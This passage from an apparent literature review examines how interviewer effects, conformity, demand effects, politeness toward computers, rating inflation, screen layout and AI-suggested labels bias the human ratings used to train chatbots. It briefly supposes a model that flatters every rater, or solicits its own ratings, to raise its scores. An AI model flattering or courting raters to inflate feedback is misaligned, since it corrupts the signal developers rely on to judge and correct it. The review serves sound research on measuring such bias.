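| 0.001 | 1.6 points | 1.05 | 1,907 |
| 0.01 | 5 points | 1.49 | 1,342 |
| 0.02 | 7 points | 1.98 | 1,010 |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 3.45 | 580 |
| 0.20 | 22 points | 10.8 | 185 |

Olson and colleagues report that estimates of interviewer effects range from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. Closely supervised telephone surveys have small effects. In *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (1986), Groves and Magilavy pooled nine surveys and found smaller effects than earlier studies had reported. They found that estimates from a single survey were unstable because most surveys used only 30 to 40 interviewers.

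Interviewer effects can be much larger in face-to-face surveys. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016), in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, calculated ρ for 48 questions in 36 countries. National averages were around 0.02 in Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, but above 0.20 in Bulgaria and Ukraine, and 0.28 in Lithuania in 2012. Interviewers tend to work in one area, so real differences between places could inflate these figures, but adjusting for region and population density lowered the variance between interviewers by only 5 per cent in Lithuania. Local differences therefore seem unlikely to account for most of that variance, although the adjustment was crude and interviewers may also differ in whom they persuade to take part.

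Interviewer effects also depend on the question. Stefkovics and Ligeti, in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, compared 31,270 values of ρ from the same European survey. Questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters were especially susceptible, and so were questions late in the interview. Preference labels are also non-factual, and in a long session many are given late.

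Interviewer effects add noise, and they also make separate questions look related when one interviewer draws high answers to both. When Beullens and Loosveldt removed the variation between interviewers, 70 per cent of the statistically significant relationships they examined became weaker. None of the 221 journal articles they checked had allowed for interviewer effects. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) treats annotator effects as the counterpart of interviewer effects. In labelling, one annotator judges many items, so ρ could describe how far labels depend on who gave them.

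But ρ measures only how interviewers differ, so it misses any influence they share. If every interviewer in Memphis had been white, the answers would have shifted as much as they did for white interviewers, and ρ could still have been zero. With equal numbers of black and white interviewers, the 23-point gap would correspond to a ρ of only about 0.05. Shared influence was a realistic danger in early polling. NORC calculated that the interviewers on five national field staffs were 74 per cent women and about 98 per cent white, and that 78 per cent had been to college. Similarly, if a model flatters every rater, comparing the raters with each other would show little of the effect.

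### Pressure from other people's answers

Interviewers rarely state their own views, but Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s tested what happens when everyone else in a group openly gives the same answer. A student sat in a group that had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The other members were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. Students repeated the wrong answer on about 37 per cent of those rounds, though about a quarter of them never did. People judging the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

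In variations on the experiment, a single opponent had almost no effect, two had some, and three produced nearly the full effect. When one other person gave the correct answer, errors fell by about three-quarters. When students could write their answers privately, errors fell to about one round in eight. Most of those who conformed aloud therefore knew the right answer but did not want to be the only one to give it.

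In 1996 Bond and Smith reviewed 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in more collectivist cultures. Franzen and Mader still found conformity when they repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland. They reported in 2023 that participants erred on 33 per cent of the critical rounds, and that paying them for correct answers reduced this to 25 per cent. When the groups gave opinions on political statements instead, participants conformed 38 per cent of the time.

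Asch's private condition suggests that raters who work alone, with no unanimous group to face, avoid most of the pressure to conform when the right answer is obvious. Working alone probably protects them less when they can't see a right answer, because other people's views then inform them as well as put pressure on them. For example, a rater who cannot check a medical claim has some reason to defer to a confident answer even when nobody is watching.

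### Answering with nobody listening

Removing the interviewer generally changes what people report about embarrassing behaviour, as would be expected if they shade their answers to suit an interviewer. Tourangeau and Yan's 2007 review of experiments found that self-completed questionnaires raised reports of illegal drug use by about 30 per cent in the median comparison.

The gap also appears on less sensitive subjects. In 2015 the Pew Research Center randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its panel to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or on the web. Answers differed by 5.5 points on average. The largest gap was on family life, where 62 per cent told an interviewer they were very satisfied, compared with 44 per cent on the web. The share saying that gay and lesbian people faced a lot of discrimination was also 14 points higher by telephone.

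NORC cites two older workplace comparisons, which resemble rating more closely. Employees gave more favourable views of their company or working conditions in interviews than on forms they filled in themselves. In one study, the gap was wider among blue-collar workers than among white-collar workers, who may have felt safer criticising the company.

Privacy does not always make answers more accurate. NORC also describes an experiment by Larsen in which aircraft dropped civil-defence leaflets over Salt Lake City, each a postcard that people could post back to the authorities. Larsen then interviewed some residents in person and others by telephone. The same share of each group claimed to have returned the card, but postal records confirmed 80 per cent of the claims made face to face and only 16 per cent of those made by telephone. An interviewer in the room seems to have discouraged boasting.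 A listener's effect on truthfulness depends on whether the respondent worries more about giving offence or about getting caught.

### Telling people what the researcher hopes to find

Several large experiments have found surprisingly little sign of demand effects, in which people shift their answers to suit a researcher's hypothesis. Such effects might be expected if people also shift their answers to suit an interviewer's supposed views.

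Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, ran five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. They repeated five well-known political science experiments and randomly told some participants what the researchers expected. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from different outlets. Some received no hint, while others read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In another version, some read the opposite prediction. The main measure was whether knowing the hypothesis changed the size of the experimental effect:

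(effect among informed people) − (effect among uninformed people)

On average, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Mummolo and Peterson then offered a bonus of 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus enlarged one effect by 14 points and another by about 5. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company. When they pooled all the experiments that offered a bonus, the bonus had no detectable effect.

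They also looked for people who might have guessed the hypothesis unaided. Those who correctly guessed the purpose of their first experiment showed a slightly larger effect in the next, though the difference could have been due to chance. Even if the whole difference came from a wish to please, it would inflate a typical effect by only 2 to 3 points, from about 18 to 21.

A less reassuring explanation is inattention. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays Gaurav Sood's argument that participants could not act on a hypothesis they had not taken in. Mummolo and Peterson's own checks give this some support. A third of uninformed participants could pick the hypothesis from a list, and stating it raised that share by only 14 to 19 points in the first survey. If stating it newly informed only 19 of every 100 participants, a 10-point demand effect among those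 19 would appear as about 2 points overall. Their results therefore show that demand rarely distorts an ordinary online experiment, but are weaker evidence about people who know exactly what someone wants from them.

Another method doesn't require guessing how much demand is present. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately pushed participants in both directions instead of hiding the purpose. For example, in a game where participants decide how much of a sum of money to give away, one group is told that the researchers want high donations and another that they want low ones. If these pushes are at least as strong as any hint in the ordinary instructions, the average answer people would give without any demand must lie between the two groups' averages.

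Researchers can use the same logic to test an experimental effect. They push the treatment group's answers down and the control group's up. If the effect remains, demand weaker than those pushes could not have produced it.

De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks with around 19,000 participants. For a weak push, they told some participants that the researchers expected people to choose more, and told others that they expected people to choose less. The average gap between these two groups was 0.13 standard deviations. For a strong push, they told participants that choosing more, or less, would do the researchers a favour, and the average gap was about 0.6 standard deviations. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, those gaps would be roughly 6 and 30 percentage points. De Quidt and colleagues consider the weak push closer to ordinary studies and conclude that typical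 demand effects are probably modest. In a later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson similarly conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

### Why weak demand effects and strong interviewer effects can coexist

The model of the respondent who partly wants to agree with the interviewer can explain both these results and those from Memphis and Virginia, though they seem to conflict. Stating a hypothesis tells participants what someone wants, which changes w, but gives them little reason to care, so δ stays near zero and their answers hardly move. The bonus and the request for a favour gave them a reason, and answers then moved further, at least in some samples. An interviewer sitting across the table gives respondents a reason without having to ask. Mummolo and Peterson cite an experiment by White and colleagues that provided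 a cue without an interviewer present. It varied the researcher's apparent race and gender in an online consent form and found no discernible effect on the results.

Sparing an interviewer's feelings is also easier than helping to confirm a hypothesis. A white voter in Virginia could see at once which answer a black interviewer might prefer. A participant in an experiment usually sees only one version of the materials, and has to imagine the other to work out which answer would support the hypothesis.

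The two kinds of research also measure different things. Interviewer studies compare the level of people's answers, while Mummolo and Peterson compared the difference in answers between two versions of an experiment. If a wish to please raises answers equally in both versions, that difference stays the same, so they could have missed a general increase in generosity.

Raters fall between the two settings. Like participants in online experiments, they usually face a screen and an employer they never meet. But they see both answers side by side, so they can more easily work out which one their employer would favour, and their pay may depend on approval of their work. There is less evidence from designs in which people see several versions. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that a widely cited reassurance about such designs is based on six experiments with convenience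 samples.

Users have less reason to please an employer, but they have talked with the system that wrote the answer. If they treat the system even slightly as a person, δ may rise above zero, and it may rise further when the system itself asks how well it did.

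## Are people kinder when the party being rated asks for the rating?

People often soften their opinion of someone who asks for it in person. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people do the same for a computer. They compared what people said about a computer when that computer asked them with what they said on another machine or on paper. In survey research, these experiments are the closest parallel to a chatbot that collects ratings of its own answers.

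### A computer that asks about itself

The first experiment had 30 participants. A computer showed them 20 facts about American culture, then a twelve-question test. It displayed the same score, eight correct, to everyone, and after each question it showed messages praising its teaching, to make the polite opinion obvious. It communicated only in text and referred to itself as "this computer", never "I". Participants then rated how well adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly" described the session. A third answered on the same computer, a third on an identical computer in another room, and a third on paper.

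People who rated a computer on that same computer scored it more favourably than the other two groups did, and their ratings varied less. Heyselaar (2023), who repeated the experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, gives the original average scores as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The reported test statistic implies a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations, far more than the 0.6 that de Quidt and colleagues produced by asking participants for a favour. A second experiment, with 30 people and a computer that spoke, had the same result.

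*Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022) reports that participants all denied that where they answered had made any difference, and said that courtesy to a computer was unnecessary. If the effect is real, asking raters whether they rated a system leniently will not detect it.

However, each group had only ten people, so a gap had to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. An experiment this small can detect only a very large effect and will tend to exaggerate any effect it detects.

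Nass and the communication researcher Byron Reeves attributed the results to evolution. For most of human history only living things, and mostly people, behaved socially, so people respond to social cues automatically, even from a machine. Their explanation became known as the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory, which predicts that experience with computers should not weaken the effect.

### Replications

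Heyselaar repeated the original procedure with 132 participants in the Netherlands in 2022. The average score was 5.7 whether participants gave their ratings on the same computer or the other one, and the ratings varied equally in both groups. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect close to the original size, but not one of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected. If participants thought the second computer would pass on their answers, they may have been polite to both. Both groups gave ratings about as high as the polite group's in the original study, which fits this explanation, but a comparison between Dutch students in 2022 and Stanford students thirty years earlier is weak evidence.

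Results with other devices are mixed. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) had 25 people try handheld computers or a smartphone and then list what they liked and disliked. People listed more dislikes and fewer likes when the device was in the room. However, they always answered on paper, so the study didn't test the effect of answering on the device itself, and Schneider points out that the groups were small and used different devices. Schneider also describes a study in which people rated a website more favourably when they gave the rating on the site itself than when they gave it on a different computer. In a smartphone version of the original experiment, people rated a phone that had taught them. Their ratings were no better when they answered on that phone than on another unfamiliar phone, but they were harsher when they answered on their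 own phone.

People have been more courteous to devices that hold a conversation. In *Media Equation Revisited*, Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009) had 63 people talk for ten minutes with Max, an animated character. Those who then answered questions from Max rated it higher than those who filled in a paper form while facing it. The researchers ruled out the explanation that participants were trying to spare the feelings of Max's programmer.

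Schneider tested an Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker with a voice assistant, on 100 students. It asked them about university life, then thanked them, apologised because their data seemed faulty, or blamed them for the fault. It then asked them to rate it, with questions such as "How polite was I?", and they answered aloud with a number from one to seven. Later they gave the same ratings on a separate computer. They rated the Echo about 0.4 points friendlier when it asked. Even the students it had blamed rated its friendliness 4.5 when it asked and 3.9 on the computer. Ratings of its competence did not differ reliably between the Echo and the computer.

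In a further experiment, the Echo coached 66 people for a quiz, either well or badly. This time there was no overall difference in friendliness. People it had coached badly rated its competence lower when the Echo itself asked for the rating (5.2) than when they gave it on the computer (5.8). Schneider interprets this as retaliation by frustrated users who had calmed down by the time they reached the computer. If so, a system that has just performed badly for someone may get a harsher rating if it asks immediately.

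In both experiments, everyone gave the spoken rating before the written one. Differences between the two could therefore come from the passage of time, or from speaking instead of clicking. Schneider recommends randomly assigning people to one kind of rating, which would separate these explanations.

Novelty does not explain the Echo results well. Half the participants in the first experiment had never used a voice assistant, but prior experience had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of the device.

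### What is known about chatbots

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a chatbot built on a modern language model asks some users to rate it and a separate page asks the others. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that CASA ("computers are social actors") will apply to chatbots because they are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer, but it does not test politeness in ratings.

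People tend to be polite to chatbots, but thanking one takes almost no effort, and someone who does it may still give a thumbs-down. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users often say "please" and "thank you". Thanks became more frequent after the first turn, which suggests that people may start out treating the chatbot like a search engine and later treat the exchange as a conversation.

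A more relevant result comes from *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a survey experiment in which chatbots sorted people's free-text answers into categories during the interview. Respondents tended to agree when the chatbots asked them to confirm a category, and they approved some wrong ones, so the chatbots assigned slightly too many. This may be politeness, or it may be the ordinary tendency to say "yes", which also appears on paper forms.

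Courtesy to machines also appears to have limits. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of everyday considerateness for robots and found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents on average rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for politeness, clarity and impartiality. They could have been satisfied or just being kind, and determining which would require a comparison with people who gave their ratings elsewhere.

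If users rate a chatbot more kindly when it asks for the rating, the effect matters most for thumbs-up buttons and star ratings, where goodwill raises the score directly. It matters less when users choose between two answers from the same chatbot, because goodwill towards the chatbot favours neither answer unless one prompts more courtesy than the other.

### Confiding in a machine

Other research seems to point the other way, because people often tell a machine things they would hide from a person. In 1996 Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler pooled 39 studies from 1969 to 1994 and found that people disclosed more about themselves on a computer than on paper or to an interviewer. The difference was larger when the alternative was a face-to-face interview and when the questions were sensitive, and smaller in more recent studies.

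Some experiments keep the conversation the same and change only what people believe about their partner. In a 2007 study by Aharoni and Fridlund, people had a mock job interview with an interviewer described as either a human or a computer. They deferred more to the "human" and did more to engage or appease it. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, which used a scripted text conversation, people made more effort to build a relationship when they thought they were talking to a person.

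*It's only a computer* (2014) predicted that patients would be less afraid to disclose things to a virtual interviewer and less concerned with the impression they made. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues found this in an experiment published the same year. All participants talked to the same animated interviewer, but those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosure and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a person did.

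Making a questionnaire seem more human does not necessarily undo this. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2003) added features such as a researcher's photograph, personal messages or different recorded voices to two web surveys and an automated telephone survey. These features had little effect on answers to sensitive questions. Answers about the roles of men and women shifted somewhat with the sex of the researcher in the photograph, as they do with the sex of a human interviewer.

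The evidence so far on AI interviewers is mostly about how people feel. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 31 of 66 participants said they felt less pressure than they would have with a human researcher. The economist Xavier Jaravel, whose team used a chatbot to interview French voters, told Fast Company Middle East that half the respondents would choose an AI again and about 15 per cent would prefer a human. Their main reason was that the AI would not judge them. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) found that people were more likely to feel at ease with an AI interviewer when the survey was short.

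These findings are compatible with the politeness experiments because the two sets of questions carry different risks. Someone who reports heavy drinking risks being judged, a fear that is weaker when a machine asks, whereas someone who calls a tutor useless risks giving offence. In the model of how respondents adjust to an interviewer, a machine may lower δ, the weight on agreement, for questions about the respondent's life but leave it above zero for questions about the machine, particularly if the machine has just said how well it did.

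People may be open with a chatbot about their own lives and still rate it generously when it asks for a rating. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites a study in which most respondents were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a person, particularly about sensitive topics. This comfort is weak evidence that they would also criticise the AI frankly.

### Students rating their teachers

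Teachers know that their students will rate them, and they can win goodwill before then. In a German experiment that Hessler and colleagues published in 2018, medical students attended a session on emergency medicine in 20 small groups. Ten groups, chosen at random, found half a kilogram of chocolate cookies in the room. All the groups had the same teachers and material. Students in the cookie groups rated the teachers about 0.7 standard deviations higher and also thought the course material was better.

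This result is less certain than 112 completed forms would suggest, because students in the same group shared a session and probably influenced one another. It also doesn't show whether the students were grateful or just in a better mood. An American experiment by Youmans and Jee in 2007 suggests that a better mood is enough, because ratings rose even though the person handing out chocolate had no connection with the course.

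A single session cannot show whether teachers learn to win favor with the students who rate them. Grading is more useful to study, because teachers do it every term and students who expect high grades tend to rate their teachers more highly. Greenwald and Gillmore argued in 1997 that lenient grading causes part of this link. Marsh and Roche replied that good teaching could produce both better grades and better ratings, and that any effect of leniency was small.

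Experiments and policy changes suggest that grades affect ratings. In 1972, David Holmes gave some students a grade one step lower than they had earned and expected, and they rated the teaching lower than did students who got the grade they expected. In 2004, Wellesley College in Massachusetts capped the average grade in most courses at B+, which forced lenient departments to mark harder but hardly affected strict ones. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana found that students' ratings of professors then fell in the departments that had to change. These results don't show how much leniency affects ratings in an ordinary course, where a lenient teacher's students may expect high grades from the start.

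Ratings can also reward teaching that works only in the short term. The United States Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone the same exams. Carrell and West reported in 2010 that professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but those students then did worse in follow-on courses. One explanation is that some professors taught to the exam, which students liked, while others taught for deeper understanding, which helped only later.

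It is harder to establish whether teachers have changed their behaviour to raise their ratings. Average grades at American colleges have risen markedly since the 1960s, and student evaluations became common over the same period. Evaluations gave teachers a reason to mark generously, but admissions, fees and students' expectations also changed, so the trend alone is not proof that evaluations raised grades.

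### Star ratings that drift upwards

Online marketplaces have a more detailed record of ratings over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large platform where employers hire freelancers and then rate them out of five stars. The average rating rose by about one star in roughly a decade, until most freelancers had nearly perfect scores.

Ratings may have risen because freelancers improved, so the researchers also looked at the written comments. They trained a model to predict stars from the words employers used in an earlier period, then applied it to later comments. The predicted ratings rose much less than the real ones, which means employers were giving more stars for work they described in similar terms.

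Private feedback supports the same conclusion. The platform also asked employers for an opinion that it did not show to the freelancer, and these answers did not rise the way the star ratings did. Some employers who were privately unhappy still gave high public ratings. When the platform later began showing a combined score from the private answers on freelancers' profiles, those answers started to rise too.

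Filippas and colleagues attribute the upward drift in ratings to employers' reluctance to harm the freelancers they rate. How much a rating harms someone depends on what others receive. Four stars is a good rating when the average is 3.8, but it can lose a freelancer work when the average is 4.8. Employers who want to avoid harm therefore give five, which raises the average and makes four stars even more harmful. This can happen without any flattery from freelancers, because the raters change their own standard.

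A bad rating can reduce a freelancer's income, but a chatbot has no income to lose, so its raters lack the most obvious reason to be lenient. Raters who choose between two answers also cannot inflate their ratings, because preferring one answer means rejecting the other. But users who grow fonder of a system may give a thumbs-up more easily, so a developer cannot tell from a rising share of thumbs-up alone whether the answers have improved.

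## Do people who label AI output and training data show the same effects?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people answering questions about politics, themselves or each other. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers tested people doing labelling work, changing the screen, the question or the help on offer but not the material being labelled. Many participants labelled tweets or tables rather than comparing chatbot answers, so the results apply only partly to preference labels.

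### Changing the screen

The largest test of layout, *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, and a tweet could be both, one or neither. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. One put both labels on a single screen, where people ticked any that applied. Two put the labels on separate screens for each tweet, with a different label first in each layout. In the last two, people judged up to 50 tweets for one label and then went through them again for the other.

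| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

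How often people applied each label varied by about 7 percentage points between the highest and lowest layouts, which is similar in size to many wording and order effects in surveys. People applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Someone who has ticked "offensive" may feel they have dealt with the tweet, while a separate screen makes them consider the other label too. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks.

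When people went through the tweets twice, once for each label, they applied each label less often when it came second, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators did worse work in the second round. Reversing the order of the labels within each tweet had less effect. The hate speech label was 1.4 points less common when it came second, and the offensive language label hardly changed. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point gap as statistically significant, but it is only about twice its standard error even if all 18,000 or so labels are treated as independent, which they may not be, because each person supplied up to 50 of them.

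An earlier experiment by Beck, Eckman and others, which Kern and colleagues summarise, found a larger order effect. People labelled 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second. For offensive language the figures were 33.8 and 35.4 per cent, so again only one label depended much on the order. Order seems to matter in this task, but the size of the effect varies too much between studies for a developer to correct for it afterwards.

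Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across layouts. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Layout may not explain all of this disagreement, because each majority came from only three people, and three new people using the same layout would also disagree with them about borderline tweets. The researchers did not run any layout twice, so they cannot separate the effect of the layout from the effect of using different people.

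The researchers then trained language models to predict the labels, using a separate training set for each layout. The models' predictions about hate speech agreed with each other much more than the human labels had, with alpha between 0.75 and 0.84, probably because training averaged out much of the disagreement between individuals. Accuracy also varied little between models. On test labels from all five layouts, it averaged 77 to 80 per cent for offensive language and 68 to 70 per cent for hate speech, with equal weight given to tweets with and without the label.

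The models did not each do best on test labels from their own layout, as they should have if each layout had led its model to learn a distinct definition of hate speech. Labels from the single screen did produce the least accurate model of offensive language, so the layout affected the models as well as the labels, but only slightly.

### What a rater saw just before

Earlier items can also change how people judge the next one. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator who scored texts for subjectivity felt that they gave a text a lower score when it followed several highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and offensive language. The researchers had shuffled the texts separately for each annotator, which does not stop the effect but makes it vary from person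 to person instead of biasing everyone in the same way.

A task completed before labelling may affect ratings much as an earlier survey question affects later answers. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who first completed a step meant to draw on their lived experience with 44 who did not. The first group gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 against 2.78. The difference was larger among people without lived experience of the subject (0.40 points) than among those with it (0.28), so the step may simply have led people to think that harm was what mattered, rather than reminding them of relevant experiences.

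### Changing the question

Only one of these experiments changed the preference question and nothing else, and it used paths through a game instead of text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants learned to steer a delivery vehicle across a grid. They lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then saw pairs of short paths and chose one from each pair.

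The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should lead people to choose the path that collected more points. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should lead them to choose the path closer to the best possible play. The researchers wrote a formula for each standard and measured how well it predicted people's choices.

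The question about immediate outcomes moved choices towards the points formula by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making did not significantly change how well its formula fitted, possibly because people in the control group were already judging by the quality of the decisions.

A second version of the game added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. Neither of the two new questions moved choices significantly towards the formula it targeted. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved choices significantly towards the other formula. The researchers had not predicted this, and because they ran several tests, it could easily be chance.

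Only nine or ten people saw each wording. The significance tests also appear to compare individual choices instead of people, so one or two unusual participants could account for a difference. The experiments are too small to establish whether rewording a preference question usually matters.

Even a reliable effect here would not quite be an instrument effect, because the questions are about different things, as with "welfare" and "assistance for the poor". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the meaning deliberately, so that people would judge by the standard that the training algorithm assumes. But a developer who rewords a question without intending to change its meaning may train the model towards a different goal.

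Showing people scores had a clearer effect than rewording. In another experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed each path's score on one of the two formulas. The instructions did not tell participants to use the scores, but their choices moved significantly towards whichever formula the scores came from. The larger groups made this effect easier to detect, so the two effects can't be fairly compared. The result resembles anchoring, although the scores were accurate, so people had good reason to use them.

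### Rating one answer or comparing two

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared two ways of judging real chatbot answers. They gave 33 computer science students 720 pairs of answers from a preference dataset that Anthropic had made public. The students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, saw both answers and chose the better one or said that neither was better. The researchers turned the separate ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner.

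A student reached the same verdict in both formats 60 per cent of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format and a choice in the other, but in about 12 per cent of cases the student's preference reversed. Constructed preferences can produce this kind of reversal between choosing and scoring. Two different students who both compared the answers side by side agreed 59 per cent of the time, about as often as one student gave the same verdict in both formats.

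These results do not show that the format caused the reversals. Students did the two tasks at different times, so some would probably have changed their minds anyway, and nobody repeated the same format, which would have helped measure how often that happened. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no evidence that comparing two answers gave more consistent labels than rating them one at a time, although developers often assume it does.

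The order of the answers made no visible difference. Students preferred the first answer in 43 per cent of comparisons and the second in 37 per cent, but they also rated the first answers slightly higher when they saw each answer alone, so the first answers were probably a little better. The survey lists in which early options have an advantage are also much longer than two answers.

### When the AI has already filled in the answer

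Developers often save time by having an AI suggest labels for people to check. In surveys, the closest equivalent is asking respondents to confirm their previous answers, which tends to leave errors uncorrected. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on how 2,784 Americans checked AI suggestions.

Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and had experts' answers to compare them with, so they knew exactly which were wrong. They randomly varied three things:

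- Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants learned that the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus of 75 pence, on top of a payment of £1.95.

The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. People who had to enter a replacement rejected fewer suggestions, much as survey respondents avoid answers that bring follow-up questions. They accepted more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall, they were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the others, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they took.

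The paper's summary emphasizes that extra work reduced engagement, but its results section describes this as a weak tendency, and the extra work did not make people less accurate. The effect on a training set depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is rarely wrong, people who avoid making corrections would score well on accuracy but miss more of its few mistakes.

The difficulty of spotting an error affected how often people caught it far more than any of the three variations did. People caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that broke the rules for what counted as valid, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judge to be right, was therefore 18 per cent for the easiest errors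 and 69 per cent for the hardest.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the high rate was due to trust in the AI. People might have made many of the same mistakes alone. They also didn't always defer to the AI. One suggestion was correct for a reason that took specialist knowledge to see, and only 21 per cent of people accepted it.

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. It was small and only a tenth of participants could win it, so a larger or more certain reward might have worked. But money may not fix this kind of mistake, because trying harder doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the rules for reporting emissions.

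First impressions also had no lasting effect. People whose first three suggestions were correct checked the rest about as well as people whose first three were wrong.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a separate survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical among them caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers only measured these attitudes, so something else that goes with scepticism, such as a habit of checking things, could explain the difference. More than half the participants had not taken the survey, and they performed like those who favoured AI. A developer who hires annotators without asking about their attitudes may therefore get fairly trusting ones.

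Agreement between annotators is a poor check on labels made with machine suggestions. Beck and colleagues point out that people who see the same suggestion may agree because they all accepted it. They cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's labels than when they labeled from scratch. For the same reason, comparing interviewers with each other misses any influence they all share.

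### Choices that raters do not remember

In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person chose and see whether the person notices. In the original 2005 experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the other face. They noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps as they happened. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the same kind of test on people comparing chatbot answers.

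Fifty people on Prolific each read 20 pairs of answers from the Anthropic data, shown side by side, and picked the better answer in each pair. For half the pairs, they then saw a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to explain why. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

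The experiment tests whether people remember an answer they have just chosen, or care enough about the choice to object when it is swapped. It does not show that raters' preference labels are easy to influence, because the swap came after the choice, when a real system would already have recorded the label. The page also showed only one answer, without its original position, so raters could not check. Wu later trains reward models on deliberately swapped labels, but the 91 per cent is not an estimate of how many real labels are wrong.

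The written explanations suggest that many people remembered their original choice but didn't object to the swap. In about a third of the swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the person had originally chosen. In another third, it was too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Only 21 per cent of explanations clearly defended features of the answer the person had rejected. Nine people who had never objected described the swapping in the final questionnaire. They may have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or not wanted to make a fuss.

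The answers may also have been hard to tell apart. Participants agreed with the existing labels for only 56 per cent of pairs, when guessing would give 50. Missing a swap is less surprising when the two answers are similar than when one is good and the other bad. The experiment is better evidence that raters hold many of these preferences weakly.

Raters' weak commitment to their choices could still affect labels if a system tells them what they preferred before they choose again. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice were more likely to choose that face later. Nobody has tested whether this happens in feedback work, for example when a chatbot tells a user they seem to like detailed answers and then offers two more answers to choose between.

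### Raters who disagree with themselves

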